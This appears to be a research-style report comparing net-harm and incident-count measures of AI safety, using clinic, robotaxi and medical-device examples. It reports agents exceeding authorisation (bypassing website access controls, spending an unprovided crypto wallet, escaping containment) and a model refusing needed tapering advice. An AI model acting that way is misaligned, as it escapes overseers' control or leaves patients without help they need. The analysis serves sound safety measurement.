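# Measuring AI safety by net harm rather than by AI-attributed incidents

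## Incidents and net harm: the two measures

There are two ways to measure the safety of a deployed AI system. One is to count the harmful events involving the system. The other is to compare the total harm in its field with the harm there would have been without the system. The two measures can give different results because AI systems often take over work that people were already doing, and people make mistakes too. A fleet of self-driving taxis can injure someone every month in a city where fewer people get hurt than before. A program can also have no incidents attributed to it while the people around it become careless and cause more harm.

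An *AI-attributed incident* is a harmful event recorded because an AI system took part in it or was said to have caused it. Counting these incidents is a way to check whether the system took part in harm. *Net harm* is the total harm in a field with the AI system in use, minus the total there would have been without it. A positive number means the system increased harm, and a negative number means it reduced harm.

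For the first measure, the OECD report *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an "AI incident" as an event where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The definition doesn't compare this harm with what would have happened without the AI, so a crash counts whether or not a human driver would have had a worse one. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI risk, defines that risk as the expected harm from a system's behaviour over a set period. This is a forecast rather than a record of past events, but it also measures gross harm.

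### Counts, exposure and rates

Suppose the number of recorded AI harms doubles in a year. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, lists four possible reasons: the systems fail more often, people report more of the failures, detection has improved, or twice as much AI is in use. An analyst can't tell these apart from the count alone, and also needs the *exposure*, meaning the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven, patients screened or posts viewed. Dividing the count of harms (the numerator) by the exposure (the denominator) gives the rate.

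Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, find three quantities mixed together in any raw count. Written as a product, they are:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that somebody records

The number of recorded incidents can rise even when a system becomes safer to use. For example, if use doubles, each use becomes a quarter less harmful, and press attention raises the share of incidents that get recorded from 20% to 30%, the count rises by a factor of 2 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 2.25.

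The measured rate of harm also depends on the denominator. In a hospital, Santoro points out, this could be every model output, every decision where a clinician responds to a recommendation, or every patient visit during which some AI was running. One hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs, so the same harms look much rarer per output than per visit. Even an accurate rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision cannot show that the AI caused them, because some patients do badly under any care. Showing causation requires a comparison with similar care without the AI.

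### The counterfactual baseline

A *counterfactual baseline* is an estimate of the harm that would have occurred had nobody used the AI system. The Inter-American Development Bank, which evaluates development programmes, notes in its glossary that nobody can observe a counterfactual, so evaluators have to estimate it from comparison groups. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's handbook on evaluation, describes the standard way to do this. Evaluators compare outcomes in a group that received the intervention with outcomes in a control group that did not, and treat the difference as the net change the intervention caused. The comparison is most convincing when the groups are allocated at random, because this evens out other differences between them on average, including those nobody thought to measure.

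When a trial is not possible, analysts usually use a *human benchmark* instead, which is the measured rate of harm when people do the same task. They multiply this rate by the exposure, such as the number of decisions. If people make 5 serious errors in every 10,000 decisions, the baseline for 80,000 decisions is 40 errors. This assumes that the 80,000 decisions are typical, which they may not be.

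Last year's total doesn't show what would have happened this year without AI. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* rates simple before-and-after comparisons as weak evidence, particularly with a single measurement on each side, because many other things could have changed in between. The government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises evaluators to document exactly how the work is done before the AI system arrives, but notes that AI may enable entirely new activities, for which it is unclear what baseline information, if any, is relevant.

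Baselines can also be very uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the same subtraction to cyberattacks, taking harm with AI minus harm without it and adding up the results across routes of attack. The harm from each route is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. The paper estimates that cybercrime would cause about $500 billion of damage a year without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which the paper treats only as a lower bound. With an interval that wide, comparing yearly totals would not reveal an AI effect of, say, $20 billion.

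### Four terms that add up to net harm

Net harm breaks down into four parts:

net harm = D − R + B + M

- **D** is the harm in the activity the AI performs. This includes *added use*, activity that would not have happened at all without the system.
- **R** is the harm that the replaced activity would have caused. The AI taking the place of an earlier way of doing the task is *substitution*.
- **B** is the change in harm that comes from altered human behaviour. People may take more risks because they feel better protected (*risk compensation*), or get worse at a task because an AI usually helps them with it (*deskilling*).
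- **M** is harm that disappears from the place somebody is measuring and reappears in another (*migration of harm*).

The formula subtracts total harm without the AI from total harm with it. With the AI, total harm is D, plus the harm from whatever people still do themselves, plus the harm elsewhere. Without it, total harm is R plus those same two items at their old levels. B and M are the changes in those two items. The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds for any numbers, provided that each harm is counted in exactly one term and the total includes the places harm might move to.

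These terms are hard to measure. Investigators can count D, at least in principle, but they can't count R directly because it is harm that never happened. B and M are each the difference between something people can observe and something they cannot. Mengesha and colleagues write that full analyses must consider net harm, which they describe as AI-related harm less the harm avoided by displacing other causes. That is roughly D − R, but much of the argument over particular systems concerns B and M.

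### An invented example

In an invented example, staff at a chain of clinics make 100,000 prescribing decisions a year, 50 of which are serious errors. An AI system takes over 80,000 of the decisions and makes 16 serious errors. Staff would have made 10 serious errors on the remaining 20,000, but they are out of practice and now make 16. No harm moves elsewhere.

| | Errors without the AI | Errors with the AI | Change |
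|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 decisions the AI takes over | 40 (R) | 16 (D) | −24 |
| 20,000 decisions staff keep | 10 | 16 | +6 (B) |
| Harm moved elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 (M) |
| Total | 50 | 32 | −18 |
| AI errors in the incident log | 0 | 16 | +16 |

So net harm is 16 − 40 + 6 + 0 = −18. Patients suffer 18 fewer serious errors a year, while the incident log goes from empty to 16 entries, each involving a real patient. The six extra staff errors are not in the log. In principle they could be, since Perset and colleagues list overreliance on AI among the ways a system can be linked to an incident. But staff made 16 errors on their own decisions, and nobody can tell which six would not have happened before the system was introduced.

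If the staff get worse and B reaches 24, they make 34 errors on their 20,000 decisions, 3.4 times their old rate, and net harm is zero. If B is above 24, net harm is positive and the clinics are more dangerous than they were before, even though the log still has 16 entries.

Two other changes have the same effect. Suppose the AI took only the easy cases, on which staff would have made 20 errors and not 40. R is then 20, and net harm is 16 − 20 + 6 = +2, although nothing about the AI's own performance has changed. Or suppose that quick, cheap decisions lead the clinics to prescribe for people who would otherwise have had no prescription. At the AI's rate of 2 errors per 10,000, another 90,000 such decisions add 18 errors to D and cancel the whole gain. The AI would still have an error rate 60% below the staff's original one. (Those extra prescriptions may do a great deal of good, but a measure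 of harm gives no credit for benefits of other kinds.)

Real records are also biased toward the errors AI causes over the errors it prevents. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, separate these two kinds of error. Their illustrative figures for cancer readings imply that, per 1,000 cases, 25 cancers are found only because of the AI and 10 are missed only because of it. A missed cancer often prompts a review and a correct diagnosis hardly ever does, so they assume that reviewers document 80% of the AI's misses and 1% of its finds. The records would then contain 8 misses and, on average, 0.25 finds. The numbers are guesses, but the direction of the bias is hard to dispute.

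### Harm by omission

If the clinics in the example had decided against the system, 18 more patients a year would have suffered a serious error. This is *harm by omission*, which happens because a useful system is missing or does not act. AI incident logs would not include these errors, because no AI was involved. The clinics' ordinary statistics would include them, but would not distinguish them from other human errors. The OECD scheme has a category for an AI's "failure to act", such as a fraud detector letting a suspicious payment through, but it covers only systems in use, not a detector that was never installed.

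The best-known argument of this kind concerns self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* presents 2017 work by RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They found that introducing the cars once they were better than human drivers, rather than waiting until they were nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. They modelled possible futures before there was much self-driving to measure. The argument has since entered politics. Zipper (2026), a sceptic writing for Bloomberg, describes many enthusiasts whose claims imply that rules slowing down robotaxis are in effect killing people.

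Claims about harm by omission also need a counterfactual. The *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard*, an advocacy page, counts road deaths in Washington since January 2023, the date it uses for the start of the city's delay in allowing robotaxis. The tally had reached 129 by December 2025, but it includes every road death, whether or not robotaxis would have prevented it. If robotaxis had done 2% of the city's driving and halved the deaths on that share (both figures are made up), the harm by omission would be a little over one death. The harm from withholding a system is the net harm the system would have removed, so calculating it requires the same four terms.

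A system that is in use can also withhold help that people need. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested language models on 60 clinical scenarios and scored each answer separately for harmful content and for necessary content it left out. In one scenario, a patient with ten days of the sedative alprazolam left asks how to taper off. Their psychiatrist has retired, their family doctor will not prescribe the drug, and stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Anthropic's Claude Opus refused to give a schedule in all five graded answers, though it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription. It gave a schedule all five times when a psychiatrist asked about the same case. Across the benchmark, Opus averaged 0.16 out of 3 for harmful content and 0.79 out of 4 for omissions. A test that scored only harmful content would have missed the omissions.

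But the measured amount of omission depends on who grades it. Opus itself produced the omission scores, following a physician's protocol. A second AI judge with a different rubric found no omission harm in 87% of the answers that Opus had marked down, and two physicians who used the second rubric agreed with that judge about as well as they agreed with each other. Graders must decide what the system should have given the user before they can score an omission, and reasonable graders differ on this.

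### The case for each measure

The argument for measuring net harm is that people at risk want not to be hurt and have little reason to care whether a human or a machine hurts them. Only a comparison of total harm counts both the errors that no longer happen and the effect of the careless staff in the example. Judging by incidents can lead people to stop a system that lowers total harm, or to keep one that raises it through side effects nobody logs. The Noema essay *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* calls this a double standard that lets people die. Lehner and Yeo give the robotaxi company Cruise as their example. In September 2023 a study found that its cars in San Francisco had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven ride-hail cars. About a week later a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped, then dragged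 her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California withdrew the company's licence, and according to Lehner and Yeo, the overall safety figures played no major part in the decision.

Defenders of incident reports can cite the same crash. A car that pulls over with a person underneath it has a particular fault, which engineers can find and fix, and no average would have led them to it. Investigators can study an incident without first estimating what would have happened otherwise. The evidence is also available at once, whereas a rare but terrible kind of failure may take years to show up in a total. Perset and colleagues say a main purpose of reporting is to learn from harms elsewhere and prevent repeats, and Mengesha and colleagues credit systematic monitoring of incidents with safety gains in aviation, nuclear power, medicines and healthcare. The injured person may also want to know what went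 wrong and who is responsible, which they can't learn from a fall in the citywide total.

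## Counting incidents that involve AI

Before anyone can count an AI incident, someone has to notice a harmful event, connect it to an AI system and record it. Sources differ so much in who does this and what prompts them that their totals do not measure the same thing.

### Databases built from public reports

A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near harms in which an AI system allegedly played a part. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes it as voluntary and crowdsourced. Anyone can submit a case, though somebody has usually written about the event already, and editors filter the submissions. Most of the top contributors come from civil society, and the entries often lack the details engineers would need to prevent a repeat. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan,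 2025) connects this gap to voluntary reporting. Developers seldom volunteer sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), even when it would help explain the failure.

The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and classify news stories on the web rather than relying on submissions, so it misses any harm that journalists don't cover. The monitor also collects hazards, which the OECD defines as events that could plausibly lead to an incident. A single entry, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), covers breaches at several companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It consists of an AI-generated summary and a short explanation of why the event qualifies.

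Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled these two sources with a third, the AIAAIC repository. They screened out news stories in which no harm had occurred, merged duplicates, and were left with 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. The OECD monitor supplied 6,129 of them and the two archives together supplied 2,872, so an analyst who switched from the archives to the monitor would count more than twice as many incidents.

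The incidents also vary greatly in size. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the AI Incident Database in counting an ongoing episode, along with any later lawsuits and investigations, as one incident. Their data includes one incident for Google's Gemini chatbot telling a student to die and one for a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

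### Reports the law requires

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order applies to manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names, currently 106, and not to individual drivers. It covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer, brake and accelerate while a person stays alert and ready to take over.

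The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. A company must report a crash only if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact to the end of the crash. The company has five days to report any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies to crashes in which a vehicle is towed away. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, the company reports the crash only if its vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

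Before the amendment, companies had to report every crash of an automated vehicle, however small the damage, and had one day to report the worst ones. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the agency extended this deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to file reports that it often did not follow up for several days. The amendment also removed most duplicate reports, and a tow-away alone no longer required a report for Level 2 systems. These changes may be sensible, but they could have reduced the number of reports in the summer of 2025 even if driving became no safer.

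Level 2 crashes are easy to miss. As NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, most of these cars belong to private owners, and a manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner reports it. A company whose cars transmit crash data automatically may therefore report more crashes than a competitor with equally safe cars but worse data. Companies also don't have to tell the agency how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Several groups asked for changes to the order in 2026, but in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to require mileage or reports of near misses. It called the order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and said it had not designed the order to compare technologies.

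For medical AI, the nearest equivalent is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of device reports, long known as MAUDE. A manufacturer must report information reasonably suggesting that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. Both kinds of report are usually due within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

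These rules work better for an infusion pump that breaks down than for an algorithm that overlooks a tumour. If the FDA cleared a program knowing that it misses some cancers, a missed cancer isn't clearly a malfunction. It may also go unnoticed for years. The reports don't reliably identify which devices contain AI, so analysts have to match product names against other lists. Because the system covers medical devices, it mostly leaves out patients who follow bad advice from general-purpose chatbots. The FDA warns against calculating rates from the database because it doesn't know how many events go unreported or how often people use each device.

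### Why a count goes up

A count of incidents can rise because of more use, more harm per use or more reporting. People often treat evidence of one as evidence of another. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes a surge in AI harm incidents to wider use of AI, but also suggests that the surge may mean current approaches to preventing harm are falling short. If wider use explains the whole rise, harm per use hasn't changed. More people may be getting hurt, which matters, but the count isn't evidence that precautions have become less effective.

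There is a limit to how much of a rise better reporting can explain. If people already record a share *s* of all harms, better reporting can multiply the count by at most 1/*s*. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, so perfect reporting would add only about 10% to that count. If the recorded collisions doubled, the true number must have risen by at least 82%, through more flights or more collisions per flight. A source that captures 2% of harms could grow fiftyfold with no change in the harm at all. For most kinds of AI harm, *s* is unknown. (A later section, on chatbots and self-harm, covers ways to separate exposure from harm when the data are this poor.)

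OpenAI's record of its own misbehaving agents is an example of a count that rises when a company discloses incidents rather than when they happen. On September 16, 2026, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports. A month later, its disclosure page listed 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The list's growth in September and October is therefore very weak evidence of how the agents behaved in those months.

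The number 19 also has no denominator. Forlini's account does not include how many runs, tasks or hours of work OpenAI checked for misbehaviour, and 19 cases in ten thousand agent runs would be far more worrying than 19 in ten billion. The cases are not equally serious either. In one, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. All 19 involve a model doing something its developer had not authorised and would not have wanted, so the count measures misbehaviour, and the harm from each case would need a separate estimate.

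Future totals will be no easier to interpret. OpenAI says it has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which should reduce the harm they can do per run. It has also extended its monitoring to all of its evaluation and reinforcement-learning traffic, which should catch a larger share of incidents, so the count could rise even as the agents become safer. OpenAI also decides which incidents to publish. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws so far would not cover these events.

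### The denominator problem

Santoro calls the missing exposure figure "the denominator problem" and considers it the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. For deepfakes, the denominator could be the number of synthetic files, of people who see them, or of situations in which one could do damage, and nobody keeps a register of any of these. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but the useful figure would be the number of hiring decisions that AI shapes, which employers don't have to disclose.

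Health care has better records, but the problem there is choosing which of them to use as the denominator. The table applies Santoro's three possible denominators to a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patient visits, in which 10 patients come to harm. Each visit involves 200 model outputs and 4 AI-assisted decisions.

| Denominator | What it includes | Total | Rate of harm | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
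| Model output | Every prediction, score or flag, even if no clinician sees it | 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Hospital systems can't trace a patient's outcome to one output |
| AI-assisted decision | Every recorded case of a clinician responding to an AI recommendation | 4,000 | 1 in 400 | Most health records don't flag these decisions |
| Patient encounter | Every visit with an AI system active in any role | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | A trivial role counts as much as a decisive one |

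The output-based rate is easy to improve without helping anyone. If a software update recalculates every risk score twice as often, the hospital produces 400,000 outputs and the rate falls to 1 in 40,000. The AI-assisted decision looks like the best of the three because it covers the moment when the AI can change a patient's care, and hospitals could count these decisions with better logging. Santoro adds that hospitals should break down any such rate by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway, since an average can hide a group that does much worse.

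American data on self-driving cars are weaker than Santoro suggests. Santoro treats self-driving as the one field where the problem largely doesn't exist, because regulators can observe both crashes and miles, but NHTSA doesn't collect the miles. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, the insurers' road safety institute. The institute could therefore count other companies' crashes but not calculate their crash rates. It also had to do a lot of cleaning on Waymo's reports before it could compare them with human crashes.

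### Harms in the wrong column

Suppose a speeding driver rear-ends a robotaxi waiting at a red light. If an airbag goes off in either car, the robotaxi's operator must file a report within five days. If the crash causes only $2,000 of damage, it goes into the operator's monthly report. Either way, it appears in a federal database of incidents involving automated driving, although the AI did nothing except wait. NHTSA meant the $1,000 damage threshold to filter out many such crashes, but IIHS points out that minor impacts can damage a driverless car's expensive sensors, making the threshold easier to exceed.

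NHTSA has reason to keep the more serious cases, because an automated system can contribute to a crash while its car is stationary, for example by having stopped somewhere dangerous. But the total does not measure the harm that AI caused. In a calculation of net harm, the red-light crash cancels out. The speeding driver would have hit a human-driven car waiting in the same place, so the crash adds equally to the harm in the AI's activity (D) and the harm in the activity it replaced (R).

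The opposite error is to leave out harm that AI causes indirectly. For example, an AI system might find flaws in widely used software, organisations might rush to patch them before attackers can use them, and one of the patches might take down a hospital's computers.

The hospital would probably record a software fault, since no AI system was running there when the harm occurred. The OECD's definition of an incident includes indirect harm, so the event could qualify, but only if someone traced the outage to the patch and the patch to a flaw that an AI had found.

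Simply adding such an outage to the AI total would also be unfair, because the patches close holes that attackers could have used. The attacks they prevented belong in the same calculation, but nobody can log attacks that didn't happen.

### What the Cruise crash revealed

Despite these faults, incident reports can show things that a rate cannot. For example, in the Cruise crash described earlier, on the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, then drove off. The driverless Cruise car braked hard but hit her before it stopped, then dragged her at up to roughly 7 miles per hour as it pulled over. She was badly injured but survived.

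A design fault caused the second movement. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions, which is reasonable after a scrape with another vehicle. Here the software misclassified a frontal impact with a person as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed still. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and updated it so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind. The update did not address the human driver or the Cruise car's first impact, which the software may have had little chance of avoiding.

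Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA described the collision and left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video Cruise showed it the next day ended when the car first stopped, and that another government agency later told it the car had moved again. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators but had connection problems, and that they never described the dragging aloud. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted in a criminal case to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

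A crash rate would not have exposed the defect. The event already counted as a crash when the car first hit the pedestrian, so the rate would have been the same if the car had then stayed where it was, as it should have. The dragging made her injuries worse, but a crash rate doesn't measure severity. A rate of serious injuries might not have exposed the defect either, if the first two impacts had already injured her seriously.

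The fault was also rare. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by then, so the expected number of such crashes was between 0.05 and 0.5. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one was between 5% and 39%. A fleet with the same defect would probably have reached 5 million miles without any sign of the problem in its crash statistics. But after one such crash, engineers could use the video and the car's logs to find the cause and change the software within weeks.

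That depended on investigators getting a full account, which the reporting system nearly failed to provide. Wei and Heim write that few reporting systems both help people learn from failures and hold companies to account, because companies are less candid when they might be fined. NHTSA responds by treating a company's report as a starting point. In 2026 it rejected proposals for independent verification of every report, saying this would delay the reports and add to the burden. It said that it checks reports against police reports, media coverage and consumer complaints, and investigates further where it sees a need.

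## Building a human baseline: robotaxi crash rates

To estimate the net harm of robotaxis, analysts need to know how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles. Waymo, the only US company that publishes its driverless mileage, reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes through June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The calculation requires only crash and mileage totals for robotaxis and for human drivers. Most of the work is making those totals comparable, and some of the decisions involved change the result substantially.

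In January 2024, researchers from industry, insurance and universities met in Washington to discuss these decisions. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025) turned the discussion into 15 recommendations in *RAVE checklist*. They advise analysts to align the two data sources as closely as possible. If some bias probably remains, they recommend testing how much it matters or making the assumption less favourable to the robotaxis. Employees of Waymo and Cruise helped write the checklist, as did two of the three researchers who wrote the IIHS study discussed below.

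### Constructing the benchmark

The first decision is which crashes to count. Human crash data come from police records, while Waymo's come from its reports under the federal Standing General Order, which include much smaller collisions. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph, and few people would call the police about that. Waymo therefore concentrates on outcomes that both sources record: a reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death.

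Towing can mislead as a crash outcome because companies tow self-driving cars that can't go back to driving themselves, including some that a person could have driven home. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that the federal reports include 791 crashes after which only the self-driving vehicle was towed, and 159 after which only the other vehicle was.

Waymo compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets. It excludes freeways, where it has driven relatively little without a human driver. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides separate freeway benchmarks for later use. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police records do not include human-driven vehicles in those situations either. The two counts are therefore consistent, but neither includes a car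 that makes two others swerve into each other.

The third step is to match location within each city. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided the map into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each. They then averaged those rates, giving each cell a weight equal to its share of Waymo's miles:

benchmark = sum over cells of (robotaxi miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell) ÷ total robotaxi miles

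Suppose people have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 3.2. If robotaxis do 60% of their driving downtown, the human benchmark should be weighted to match, which raises it to 5.6. Compared with the unweighted rate, a robotaxi service exactly as safe as human drivers would look 75% more dangerous.

Chen and colleagues found that weighting raised the injury-crash benchmark by 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix. Weighting can also lower a benchmark. Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 miles in San Francisco in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, so comparing those miles with a citywide average would have overstated its safety relative to human drivers. Chen and colleagues all worked for Waymo, but the company publishes its mileage for each cell, so others can repeat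 the calculation.

Time of day also affects the benchmark. Waymo did 40.5% of its San Francisco driving between 6:30 pm and 3 am, while human drivers did 24.1% of theirs in those hours. Chen and colleagues estimated that adjusting for this difference would raise the city's injury benchmark by another 5%. Waymo's published comparison omits the adjustment because the human mileage data are annual averages. Waymo (2026) has since developed benchmarks for four areas that account for the hour and the day of the week.

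The fourth step corrects for crashes that people never report. The federal government estimates that 32% of injury crashes don't reach the police, so the full number would be the recorded number divided by 0.68, or 47% more. Waymo applies this correction to its benchmark for injury crashes, but not to its benchmarks for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries.

### Crashes and crashed vehicles

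The two rates also have to use the same unit. Waymo explains this with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, but it involves two vehicles, so the rate is 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

Suppose a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with a car outside its fleet. The company doesn't know how far the other car has travelled, so it records one crash in 100 miles. If an analyst compares this with the human figure of 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, the robotaxi appears twice as dangerous, although each driver in the example had one crash in 100 miles. The correct comparison is with the human rate of crashed vehicles, which is also 1 per 100 miles.

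Not every crash involves two vehicles, so the error is usually a little smaller than a factor of two. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, a ratio of about 1.8. The error is easy to make because official summaries often list only the number of crashes. An error of the same ratio in Waymo's injury figures would shrink the 82% reduction to about 68%.

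Counting crashed vehicles doesn't reveal how many people were hurt. The federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash, so a crash with one bruised passenger and a crash with four both count once.

### The result through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. At that rate, human drivers would have had 3.77 × 271.3 = 1,023 injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo had 0.67 × 271.3 = 182, which is 841 fewer. Waymo's count includes injury crashes involving its cars, whoever was at fault.

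The total is a sum over five cities with very different benchmarks.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 128 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 498 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 109 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 58 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 49 |
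| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 841 |

(The city figures in the last column add up to 842 because of rounding.)

San Francisco's benchmark is more than three times that of Phoenix, mainly because San Francisco is a compact, crowded city where cars constantly meet other cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, has long stretches of suburban road where a driver can cover many miles and meet few of them. The location weighting explains only a little of the gap, since removing it with the multipliers that Chen and colleagues calculated in 2024 still leaves San Francisco's benchmark about three times as high. The correction for unreported crashes explains none of it because it raises both benchmarks by the same proportion.

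San Francisco therefore has a large effect on the total, accounting for 30% of the miles but 59% of the 841 crashes avoided. An error in its benchmark would change the total much more than the percentage reduction. If the true benchmark were half as high, the total would fall by a third, to about 565, but the overall reduction would only drop from 82% to 76%.

Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag went off (357 fewer) and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death (55 fewer). The second figure implies that Waymo had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo's count could rise, because it relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as unknown until it gets the report.

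The last step is to calculate how much chance could have affected these numbers. Waymo treats crashes as independent rare events, so it models the number of crashes with a Poisson distribution. With 182 crashes observed, the 95% interval for the underlying average is about 157 to 210, which corresponds to a reduction of between 79% and 85%. With only 3 serious crashes, the interval is about 0.6 to 8.8, or a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Both intervals assume the benchmark is exact.

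### How much the choices matter

The table removes two of the adjustments from the injury benchmark. The figures without location weighting are approximate because they use the 2024 multipliers and leave Austin and Atlanta unchanged.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Waymo publishes it | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% | 514 |
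| Without location weighting | 2.95 | 77% | about 620 |
| Without either | 2.01 | 67% | about 360 |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction falls to 74%, well outside the statistical interval of 79% to 85%. So the uncertainty about how many crashes people report is greater than the uncertainty from chance. The RAVE checklist discusses this case and favours showing results with and without the correction.

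Some correction is surely right, because people leave some injury crashes unreported, whereas Waymo is legally required to report its own and its cars have many sensors to detect them. But 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. The airbag comparison is a partial check, since it uses no correction and still shows an 82% reduction. A reasonable estimate of the reduction in injury crashes is between 74% and 82%, and the reduction is large even without either adjustment.

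The estimate has also changed little as the mileage has grown. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* found 85% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. Jang gives the published version's figure as 80%. At that mileage, one extra crash is enough to produce the difference.

### The IIHS study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger published the full version of the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. They removed minor crashes from the robotaxi total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, merged duplicates, and dropped incidents that weren't crashes or that happened off public roads or under manual driving. That left 736 crashes across all companies.

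They then read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known brand. They kept the 159 of 736 crashes (22%) for which they answered yes or maybe. Waymo's driverless cars, which had driven about 50 million miles, were involved in 64 of these.

Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49.

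| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Main outcome | Crashes with a reported injury | Crashes a reasonable person would report to the police |
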